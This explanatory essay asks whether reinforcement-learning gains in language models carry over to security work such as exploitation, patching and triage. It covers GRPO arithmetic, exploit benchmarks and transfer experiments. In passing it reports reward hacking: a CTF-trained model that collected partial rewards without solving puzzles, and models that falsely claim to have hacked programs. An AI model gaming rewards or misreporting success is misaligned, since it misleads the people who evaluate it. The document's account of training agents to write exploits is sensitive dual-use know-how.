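# Will advances in reinforcement learning carry over to security work, and what would a security-specific training programme need?

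## How reinforcement learning trains language models, and what security work consists of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now rely on it to improve those models at mathematics, programming and long tasks that involve operating software. Security work is closely related to programming. People who do it look for weaknesses in software and networks, show what an attacker could do with them, watch for attacks and repair the flaws. Both attackers and defenders now use language models for much of this work.

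An organisation that wants models to be good at security can wait for general training to produce that skill, or pay for training on security tasks. The better choice depends largely on where the rewards come from, and therefore on how the training works and what counts as success in each part of security work.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model starts as a large set of numbers, its parameters, with random values. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text. Nobody has to label or grade the text. A model that predicts well has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount about how programs behave, but only to the extent that the text contained them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports an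 early measurement of this. The researchers wrote 164 small programming problems and ran each answer against unit tests, short programs that check whether code does what it should. GPT-3, a general model, solved none of them. Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code, solved 28.8% with one try per problem.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a small set of examples chosen to show the desired behaviour, such as a question with a good answer or a task with a worked solution. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex on correct, self-contained functions, its score rose to 37.7%. In security, the examples might be write-ups of solved puzzles or transcripts of an expert's working session. The drawback is that somebody has to supply the solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) makes the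 stronger objection that human examples limit how capable the model can become, because training it to copy people does not encourage it to find methods people don't use.

Many developers then add preference tuning, in which a second model, trained on judgements about which of two answers is better, scores the first model's answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that second model with a program. The program checks each of the model's attempts at a task, and training makes the passing attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the open model family Tülu 3, introduced the name. Its grader gave 10 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else, and a penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point. For mathematics, the grader compared answers with an answer key. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book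 about failed training runs, distinguishes the methods by saying that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgment.

DeepSeek-AI applied the method without any demonstrations. It skipped supervised fine-tuning and rewarded a pretrained model for correct final answers in mathematics, programming and logic, and for laying out its answers in the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The company did not use learned judges for these tasks because it had seen models exploit such judges in large-scale training. Obtaining the reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

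The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one answer. So the company trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, first on some supervised examples, then with reinforcement learning, then with more supervised fine-tuning, and then with reinforcement learning again. When someone credits "reinforcement learning" with making a model better at security, other kinds of training usually contributed too, and outsiders can seldom separate their effects.

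### How GRPO turns scores into learning

A reward of 1 or 0 does not yet say how to change the parameters. Some attempts succeed because the task was easy, and a sensible rule should make less of those. The usual rule in open work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, proposed as a cheaper version of an older algorithm, PPO. PPO trains an extra network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the extra network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage:

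advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts one task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the mean, is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8) = 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This is 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 for a success and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for a failure. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts somewhat more probable and every token in the failed ones somewhat less probable, in proportion to these advantages. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drift keep the model from changing too abruptly.

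If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65. With four successes, each would have got +1. A rare success therefore gets more weight individually, but the task as a whole has less effect on the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with pass-or-fail rewards the strength of a task's total update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(k(G − k))/G for k successes in G attempts. That gives 0.33 for one success in eight, 0.43 for two and 0.50 for four.

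If all eight attempts fail, each earns the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, however much computing the attempts used. The same holds when all eight succeed. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used variant of GRPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of tasks with mixed results. This prevents groups with zero advantage from diluting the update, but it doesn't help the model learn from a task it cannot yet solve, and hard security tasks produce many groups in which every attempt fails.

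Small rewards for partial progress can backfire. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained a small model on code-breaking puzzles, using GRPO with groups of eight attempts. A correct solution earned 1.0, but a properly formatted answer earned 0.1, a valid request to run code 0.2, and code that ran without error 0.5. An attempt that solved nothing could therefore earn 0.8. On hard puzzles, where correct solutions were rare, the model learned to collect the minor rewards, and Muzsai and colleagues ended up training only on the easy puzzles.

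In its basic form, GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a successful session of two hundred commands reinforces the wasted commands along with the decisive one. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which requires a way to judge individual steps.

The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimate it by making n attempts, counting the c that succeed, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then average over tasks. For the group of eight above, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. The simpler calculation, 1 − 0.75⁴, gives 0.68, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. More attempts can raise the success rate substantially. Codex went from 28.8% with one sample per task to 70.2% with a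 hundred.

A high pass@k is more useful when someone can tell which attempt worked. An attacker with a copy of the target program can find out by running all hundred attempts, but an analyst with a hundred conflicting opinions about one alarm still doesn't know which to believe. Pass@k is also relevant to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Verma titles a chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", meaning that training makes the model reliable at what it could already do occasionally. GRPO gives this view some support, since a task with no successful attempts contributes nothing to training. But the model changes during training, and a task it can't solve in the first week may give two successes in eight attempts by the third.

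### The chain of security tasks

A program might set aside memory for a 64-character name but never check the length of the input. A longer name then overwrites neighbouring memory. Security people call the missing check a vulnerability, and most of their work consists of steps in turning such a mistake into an attack, or in working back from an attack to a repair.

| Step | The work | A checkable success |
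|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Search a program for weaknesses without being told where they are | The submitted input makes the program misbehave, through a flaw not already counted |
| Proving it | Write a proof of concept (PoC), an input or program that shows the flaw is real | The input triggers the expected error in the flawed version and not in the repaired one |
| Exploiting it | Turn the flaw into a working attack, an exploit | The attack retrieves a secret that only unauthorised code could reach |
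| Moving through a network | Use one captured machine to reach others | The agent returns a secret from a machine that was closed to it at the start |
| Detecting an intrusion | Recognise an attack in logs and network traffic | The alarms match the events of a staged attack and leave ordinary activity alone |
| Triaging alerts | Decide which alarms are real and which come first | The verdicts match the known cause of each alarm |
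| Patching | Change the code so that the flaw is gone | The PoC no longer works and the program's own tests still pass |

The attacking steps have the firmest checks. David Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief AI and science officer of the security company Bugcrowd. Brumley (2026), in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, a conference talk, insists that a grader should run something and look at the outcome, because models readily claim to have hacked a program when they have not. A model that names a suspicious function may be guessing. An input of several hundred letter A's that crashes the program settles the matter. (Bugcrowd supplies AI companies with training environments of this kind, so Brumley has a commercial interest in their use, but on this point the argument stands by itself.)

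Finding flaws is harder to grade than the table suggests, because real programs contain flaws that the grader's designer doesn't know about. According to Brumley, half of the hand-built programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, had vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. A grader with a single right answer rejects such discoveries, while one that accepts any crash will keep rewarding the model for the easiest crashes.

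Getting from a crash to control of the program also takes much more work. In the example, the attacker would have to make the spilled characters overwrite a stored address, so that the program jumps to code the attacker chooses. Modern systems have defences against this, and an exploit often has to defeat several in turn, each with a different technique. A stack canary is a secret value next to the stored address, and the program stops if the value has changed. Address randomisation moves code and data to unpredictable places each time the program starts. A sanitizer, a tool compiled into a program to report memory errors, is an excellent grader for a PoC, but it halts the program at the first error, so an exploit needs a build without one.

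Checks are less reliable for defensive tasks than for offensive ones. Patching has the most reliable checks of the defensive tasks, but a patch that only blocks the one known input that triggers the bug can pass, and a program's own tests seldom cover everything it does. For detection, someone has to stage attacks and record exactly what happened and when. Triage has the least reliable checks, because the "known cause" of an alarm is often an earlier analyst's opinion, and a model that learns from it will learn the analyst's mistakes too.

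### The tests

Several standard tests recur in the evidence. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are contest puzzles where the player exploits a planted flaw to obtain a secret string called the flag. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on real flaws in open-source software. In each task, the agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) must reproduce a known flaw by writing an input that triggers it.

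*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym stops, giving the agent an input that already triggers a flaw and requiring a working exploit. Its 898 tasks cover ordinary programs (520), the Linux kernel (193) and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser (185). The agent has to retrieve a flag that only unauthorised code can read. A second AI agent then checks the record of the attempt to see whether it used the intended flaw or an easier one. Brumley's objection to AI judges does not really apply here, because retrieving the flag has already proved that the attack worked.

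ExploitBench, which Brumley helped to build, covers 41 flaws, all in V8, and grades each attempt on a ladder of 16 capabilities. These include triggering the flaw, reading and writing memory freely inside V8's sandbox (a fenced-off region meant to contain the damage), doing the same outside it, and running arbitrary code. V8 is so hard to exploit that most attempts would score zero under a pass-or-fail rule, but the ladder shows how far each one got.

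SEC-bench Pro is the successor to SEC-bench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents write PoCs and patches for real flaws in open-source software. Cyber ranges are simulated networks for practising attack or defence. A typical measure is how many steps of a planned attack the agent completes, from the first foothold to the final target.

### Why security might need training of its own

The argument that general training will suffice is that security work resembles programming. Both involve code and long sessions with the same tools, and a machine can often check the results. Some evidence suggests that gains from reinforcement learning spread to related tasks. Shao and colleagues trained on questions from two mathematics collections and saw improvement on every other mathematics test they ran, in English and in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did well on graduate-level science problems as well as on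 mathematics and code, but remained limited at writing and open-ended questions. In the smaller Tülu 3 model, training on mathematics and on following instructions raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the score on Chen and colleagues' programming problems stayed at 83.9%. These are small or early systems and prove little about today's largest models. They do suggest that gains depend on how similar a task is to the training tasks, and nobody can tell in advance how similar security work is to ordinary programming.

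One reason to think it is still some way off is the machine time required. Checking a mathematics answer means comparing two strings, whereas each attempt in ExploitGym may run for two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged about 257 model calls per successful attempt. Sixteen attempts at one such task, the group size DeepSeek-AI used, could take 32 hours of machine time, and all sixteen could still fail.

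Security work also involves opponents who adapt. Defenders added stack canaries, address randomisation and V8's sandbox because earlier attacks worked, whereas a mathematics problem does not change when people learn to solve it. A training environment includes only the attacks and defences that existed when it was built. A model trained to attack may therefore become very good against those defences and much less good against later ones, and a model trained to recognise last year's intrusions may be much worse at recognising new ones.

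Much of the relevant state in security work is also hidden. A programmer can usually read all the code and run it as often as necessary. An attacker does not know how the target's memory is laid out or what is beyond the first machine on a network, and a defender does not know whether there is an intruder at all. Training environments remove some of this difficulty, though not entirely by design. An ExploitGym agent can ask for a fresh copy of the target after a failed attempt, but an attacker on a live system cannot, and the failure may have crashed the service or alerted its owners. Brumley makes a similar point about discovering flaws: telling a model that a program contains one gives it information a real auditor would not have.

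Mistakes are also more serious in security work. A failed test sets a programmer back a few seconds, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and enough of them will cause analysts to miss the real one. A grader that counted only the intrusions caught would give full marks to a model that flagged everything.

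## Stating the question so that it can be tested

The claim that advances in reinforcement learning will carry over to security can mean at least three things, each of which requires different evidence and matters for different decisions.

### Three meanings of transfer

Capability transfer is improvement on security tasks from training on other tasks. An example would be a model getting better at writing exploits after training only on mathematics and ordinary programming. Method transfer means that training methods that work on other tasks also work on security tasks. An example would be GRPO, with a sanitizer as the grader, making a model better at writing proofs of concept. Transfer within security is improvement on one kind of security task from training on another, as when practice on CTF puzzles makes a model better at writing patches.

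Capability transfer, method transfer and transfer within security can each occur without the other two. Capability would transfer without the method if general training made a model better at reading code, and so raised its exploitation score, but reinforcement learning on exploitation tasks did nothing because every attempt in every group failed. Only the method would transfer if training on CTF puzzles doubled a model's score on new puzzles, which mathematics training had left unchanged, but did not make the model better at finding flaws in real software. Transfer within security is less likely to occur alone, but it would if supervised fine-tuning on written CTF solutions improved patching while general training did not, and reinforcement learning failed on every security task the developer tried.

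Anyone deciding whether to wait for better general models needs to know about capability transfer. Once a team has decided to train, it needs to know whether the methods work on security tasks at all and, if so, how far the gains spread. If the gains stay within one kind of task, the team has to build environments for every kind it cares about.

### The transfer ratio

Capability transfer is a matter of degree. The transfer ratio measures it by dividing the security gain from general training by the gain from security training of equal cost, from the same starting model:

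transfer ratio = (score after general training − starting score) ÷ (score after security training − starting score)

A hypothetical model solves 20% of a set of security tasks, and 32% after general training. A second copy of the original model solves 44% after security training that costs the same. The gains are 12 and 24 percentage points, a ratio of 12/24 = 0.5, so general training improved security skill half as much as security training did for the same money.

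A ratio of 1 would mean that aiming the training at security made no difference. A ratio of zero means that general training doesn't improve the model at security, and a negative ratio means that it makes the model worse. If security training produces no gain, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. In that case method transfer has failed, and the ratio can't be used to measure capability transfer.

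The ratio depends on what "equal cost" includes, so two analysts with the same results could legitimately report 0.5 and 0.8. Attempts at security tasks take so much machine time that the same budget pays for far fewer of them than attempts at mathematics problems. Including the cost of building the security environments leaves less money for training and raises the ratio.

Small tests make it unreliable as well. On the 40 tasks of Cybench, a rise from 20% to 32% is about five more tasks solved, with a standard error of roughly 10 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. On CyberGym's 1,507 tasks the standard error of the same rise is about 1.6 points. (Both figures treat the two scores as independent samples.)

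The ratio also doesn't measure the combined effect of both kinds of training. In the example, adding both gains to the starting score gives 56%. The real result could be lower if both kinds of training teach the model to check its work, or higher if general training makes the model able to solve some hard security tasks and security training then makes it reliable at them.

### What can fake or hide transfer

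Developers train models to decline requests that look like attacks, and a test normally records a refusal as a failure. Suppose the invented model could solve 40% of the tasks but refuses half of them, which gives the recorded 20%. Security training that only stopped the refusals would double its score. That would add 20 points to the denominator of the ratio without adding any skill, and general training would look poor by comparison. General training can also hide a real improvement if it makes a model more cautious.

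Scores also depend on how much a model may write, how long it may run and how many tries it gets. If a newer model gets a larger token budget than its predecessor did, some of its apparent gain comes from the extra tokens.

When a new commercial model scores higher on security than its predecessor, the rise does not show whether reinforcement learning helped, because the newer model usually has a bigger or better pretrained model underneath as well as more reinforcement learning. Its pretraining data probably also include more text about security, such as the write-ups that CTF players publish of the puzzles they solve. A model that has learned techniques from write-ups is better at security, but that improvement comes from pretraining. If the training data contain the test problems or their solutions, which is called contamination, the score partly measures memory. Tests built from known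 flaws in open-source software are at risk of contamination because the repairs are public.

A model's score can rise because it has learned the expected answer format, even if its underlying ability has not improved. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a study of training on mathematical counterexamples, the starting model scored 0.13 on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, largely because it did not put its answers where the grading software checked for them. Supervised fine-tuning, which taught it the expected layout, raised the score to 0.55, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.65. Comparing only the first and last scores would greatly overstate how much reinforcement learning transferred. An agent's score can similarly depend on its harness, the set of prompts, tools and control software through which the model acts. *ReTerm* (2026),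 which trains agents for command-line work, ran the same tasks under four harnesses to separate the effect of the harness from that of the tasks.

Finally, training may have drawn out a skill the base model already had rather than taught it a new one. The difference may not matter to someone who wants a working tool, but it matters a good deal to someone planning a training programme, because skills the base model lacks may need another kind of training.

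### Transfer between mathematics, code and other subjects

Nearly all controlled evidence on transfer comes from outside security. One of the two studies in *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) was observational. It compared 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning with the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

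Individual models varied widely around those averages. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points in its own subject and 24 elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models scored lower than their starting models even in the subjects they had trained on. Those eight had no gains to transfer, so the negative average is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks.

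Hu and colleagues avoid this problem in their interventional study. They trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from a single subject. No copy improved significantly on the other two subjects combined, and the mathematics and programming copies got significantly worse. Mathematics training raised the mathematics score by 3.13 points and lowered the combined score on the other subjects by 1.81. It did improve programming, and more consistently than programming training improved mathematics. Both kinds of training lowered scores on the knowledge-heavy questions. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains spread between subjects with similar patterns of reasoning and can vanish where the patterns differ.

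If that holds for security, training on code should help models write exploits and patches, but help much less with triage, which often means weighing incomplete evidence. However, the models were small, and the result depended partly on which model was trained. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a different model, Llama-3.2-3B, scores outside mathematics rose by 1.41 points.

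Other comparisons suggest that the training method is part of the explanation. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that only some carried the gains to other subjects. Reinforcement learning on mathematics transferred better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same problems. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found a similar contrast when they changed the rules or the visual appearance of a task after training. Models trained by reinforcement learning coped with the changes, whereas models trained by SFT had memorised the old rules. The reinforcement learning models still needed some fine-tuning first, to stabilise the format of their answers. However, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites earlier work in which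 small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers matched or beat those trained by reinforcement learning.

The choice of training domain also matters, and mathematics may be a poor choice. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one of six domains at a time, each time making two passes through 1,000 questions. Training on questions about tables raised the score on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by 5.0. Mathematics was among the domains that transferred least. Training on a plain mixture of all six domains gave better results on every domain than training on any single one.

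Yang and colleagues also give a simple account of why training on one domain helps another. Each training step moves the parameters a small distance η in the direction that most reduces the loss (a measure of error) on the current domain, i. To a first approximation, the effect on another domain, j, is:

loss on j after the step ≈ loss on j before the step − η × (gᵢ · gⱼ)

Here gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients, which point in the direction in which the loss on each domain rises fastest. When the two directions agree, their product is positive and the step helps both domains, but when they conflict, progress on one domain undoes some of the progress on the other. Yang and colleagues use this agreement to decide which domain to sample next. A developer could in principle measure it between general and security tasks before paying for a full training run. But GRPO gets its gradient from groups of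 attempts with mixed results, so a security task that no attempt solves gives no direction to compare.

Tasks without a firm check are a separate difficulty. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on open-ended chat, scored by a learned judge, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics itself. But gains on open-ended tasks required a learned judge, and training with a checking program levelled off whatever the prompts were. The experiments covered only single answers, but they suggest that training on checkable puzzles may not improve incident reports or triage notes much.

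### Transfer between agent tasks

Most security work takes many steps with tools, so experiments with agents are a closer comparison. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five simulated environments and tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game based on Minecraft (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The models improved by an average of 3.3 to 3.4 points in environments they had not trained in. For comparison, training in ALFWorld raised the larger model's score there by 65 points.

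The transfer ratio is the gain from training elsewhere divided by the gain from training in the test environment. We can calculate it roughly here because the design includes a model trained in each test environment. The table gives the ratio for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Trained in | Tested in WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | – | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.56 |
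| SearchQA | 0.32 | – | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.61 |
| TextCraft | 0.17 | 0.07 | – | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| ALFWorld | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.05 | – | 0.27 |
| BabyAI | −0.32 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 | – |

The median is about 0.09, and five of the twenty values are negative. The four BabyAI values are among the highest partly because the untrained model already scored 67% on BabyAI, so training on BabyAI itself could add little. The runs probably used different amounts of compute, since an ALFWorld attempt could last 30 turns and a SearchQA attempt only five.

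Xi and colleagues examined why training in one environment helped or hurt performance in another. The untrained model tended to paste a whole instruction into WebShop's search box. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details instead, and its WebShop score rose from 28.6% to 47.1%. Models trained in BabyAI, which lists the valid actions at every step, came to depend on that list, and the WebShop score fell to 10.3%. A security environment that listed which services on a machine were worth attacking could cause a similar problem.

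Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or the simulated laboratory SciWorld, and tested it in the others. Training lowered the score in 16 of 18 such comparisons. For instance, training in Sokoban raised the Sokoban score by 36 points but cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%.

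The model's starting point explains some of the disagreement with Xi and colleagues. The original Llama model could hardly use WebShop, so Liu and colleagues had first given it 20 steps of reinforcement learning there. Much of the skill that Sokoban training wiped out was therefore newly acquired. In a second version, where supervised fine-tuning had already covered WebShop, the same Sokoban training lowered the WebShop score only from 38.3% to 34.0%. Fine-tuning did not protect performance in an environment it had not covered.

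Liu and colleagues also found that training did less damage when the environment gave the agent more to read and required longer plans. Realism mattered less, since training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle did less damage than training on the realistic household tasks. To test the effect of reading, they added irrelevant text to what the agent saw. After Sokoban training with this text, the WebShop score was 24.8% instead of 15.0%, still well below the score before training. The explanation is tentative because the study used only four environments, but it suggests that removing ordinary clutter from a security environment may be a mistake.

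More varied tool training has given better results. *ReTerm*'s 9-billion-parameter model beat its starting model on all four benchmarks outside its training domain. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes a stage of reinforcement learning on about 2,000 general tool-use tasks, which raised scores on two outside agent benchmarks by 7.8 and 9.8 points. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that span several services, such as booking a flight, a hotel and a restaurant that fit together. Its 8-billion-parameter model improved by 28 points on combinations of services that occurred in training and by 16 on new combinations. The new combinations used familiar services, so this is a modest form of transfer, but it resembles one that security needs, since an attack combines steps that an agent may have practised separately. Separate practice may not be enough. In Yu and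 colleagues' analysis, the same model never met all the requirements of a multi-service task after training only on single-service tasks, but did so 8.3% of the time after training on combined tasks.

The most encouraging results come from larger models. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. None involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model also ran a formal test of its work in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. The training combined supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's attempts with reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

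A later experiment, by Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used reinforcement learning alone. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks. It improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried, by between 4.7 and 20.0 points. Three of the results:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
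|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to existing software) | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (new features) | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 67.4% | 82.0% |

Larger token budgets probably do not explain the DeepSWE gain, since the median attempt there fell from 150 steps to 98. Contamination from the training tasks is also unlikely, because Mehta and colleagues collected them before four of the six benchmarks came out. Those four contain three independent sets of tasks, and the improvement over these three sets was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

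Both experiments call for caution because they come from Surge AI, which also built the training tasks, and each rests on a single training run. The 20-point gain is four extra tasks out of 20. For DeepSWE, Mehta and colleagues used a published starting score of 31.0%, but their own run of the same model with the same harness gave 26.5%, so scores on a test of this size can differ by a few points without any training. Terminal-Bench 2.1 includes some security tasks, but the gain is for the whole benchmark and could have come entirely from the other tasks.

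The agent experiments suggest that neither a flat yes nor a flat no is right. Small models trained in one narrow environment improve little on other tasks and sometimes get worse, while large models trained on varied, carefully graded work can improve on tasks quite unlike those they trained on. Nobody has yet tested the effects of model size and task variety separately, so it isn't clear which matters more.

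### New skills, or old ones made reliable?

Mehta and colleagues think their coding model mainly learned how to finish work. Before training, the model's failed DeepSWE attempts typically passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. The approach was roughly right, but the model missed a requirement or two. After training, it checked its work against the whole specification.

This fits one side of a long-running dispute. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given many attempts. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what RLVR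 can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, could add new patterns of reasoning.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering it over many attempts. In a hypothetical case, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. After training, it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40, so pass@1 rises from 5% to 60%. But with 100 attempts at each task, the base model has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% chance of solving each one, while the trained model still solves only 60% of them.

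*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning with a suitable curriculum can teach a model to solve tasks its base model could not. This is plausible, since a model that has improved on easy tasks can begin to earn rewards on harder ones. Kimi K2.7 Code solved none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 before training and five afterwards, but this doesn't establish the claim, because the untrained model attempted each task only once. It might have solved some of them given a hundred attempts, as its near misses on DeepSWE suggest.

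The agent experiments contain better evidence for a limit. Liu and colleagues' Llama model made no real progress in SciWorld, even with extensive reinforcement learning, until they fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then added 20 points, and 42 when they trained for longer. In the office-task experiment, Mehta and colleagues also began with a stronger model's attempts, because the base model rarely solved a task in four tries. So reinforcement learning probably can extend what a model does, but it needs some initial success to work from, and in both cases imitation supplied it.

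For security, the dispute is partly about who benefits. Reliability matters more to a defender judging an alarm than to an attacker, who can run the base model hundreds of times and test every exploit. If Yue and colleagues are right, teaching a model techniques that its base model never produces will require demonstrations or more pretraining.

### What each argument predicts for security

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 300 training environments, argues that transfer between tasks depends on whether they require the same underlying abilities, whatever their subject. On that view, "security" is too broad a category for a single prediction, and the arguments on both sides are more useful when applied to particular tasks.

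The simplest argument for transfer is that security work involves reading code. An agent that has learned to trace how a large program handles its input can use the same skill to find a missing length check. If transfer comes mainly through reading code, general programming training should help most with finding flaws and writing patches, and least with moving through a network, where there may be little code to read. The transfer ratio for patching could be close to 1.

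If the gains come from better tool use, they should spread more widely. Security agents work in a command line, run programs, read error messages and search files, much as programming agents do, so they should improve on cyber ranges as well as on code-reading tasks. The gains should be smaller where the agent needs tools rarely used in ordinary programming, such as those for examining a compiled program without its source code. Experience with BabyAI suggests that even a small change in what the interface provides can undo the gains.

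Persistence may be the most important of the shared habits. An exploit that is 86% complete normally scores nothing, so a model that stops leaving out the last requirement could improve sharply without learning anything new about security. If so, the gains should be larger on long tasks than on short ones. On ExploitBench's ladder of capabilities, more attempts would reach the upper rungs, but the number that trigger the flaw at all would change little.

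The main argument against capability transfer is that security depends on specialist knowledge. Escaping V8's sandbox, for example, takes techniques that a programmer never needs and that careful checking won't supply. If so, general training should improve PoCs much more than exploits. One way to test the argument is to give the general model a description of the relevant technique and let it try again. If the gap to the security-trained model closes, the general model lacked only knowledge, and fine-tuning on write-ups might be cheaper than reinforcement learning. If the gap stays, the security-trained model has learned something from practice that a description doesn't convey.

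Defences change in response to attackers, so skills tied to particular defences should lose value on software released after the training. This threatens security training at least as much as general training. A security-trained model may be far ahead of a generally trained one on the defences it practised against, but only slightly ahead on new ones. The transfer ratio would then be higher on recent targets than on old ones, and a programme that tested its model only on old targets would overestimate the benefit of its training.

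The rarity of success on hard security tasks is mainly an argument against method transfer. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a group of attempts teaches the model nothing if they all succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of this in a group of G attempts is q^G + (1 − q)^G. For groups of eight, Mehta and colleagues calculate that it happens 43% of the time when q is 10%, and 66% when q is 5%. At 1%, the same formula gives 92%. If the argument is right, reinforcement learning on these tasks will do almost nothing for a weak model and will begin to work once the model succeeds occasionally.

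General training could raise a model's success rate enough for security training to be effective. An increase from 1% to 10% raises the share of useful groups from 8% to 57%. A developer who measures a low transfer ratio on exploitation tasks might therefore still do better to improve the general model first, because the model would then have far more successful attempts to learn from during the same security training.

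## What general training already gives on security tests

The strongest case for capability transfer rests on Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic first gave it only to selected partners because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and believe the capabilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy."

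Anthropic's statement is narrower than "the model had no security training". It would still be true if the pretraining text included thousands of write-ups of CTF puzzles, or if the programming tasks included repairing vulnerabilities. It might even be true if the reinforcement learning tasks included a few security puzzles, as long as nobody had set out to teach the model to write exploits like these. The statement is also the developer's own testimony rather than the result of an experiment, which would need a second copy of the model trained without any security material.

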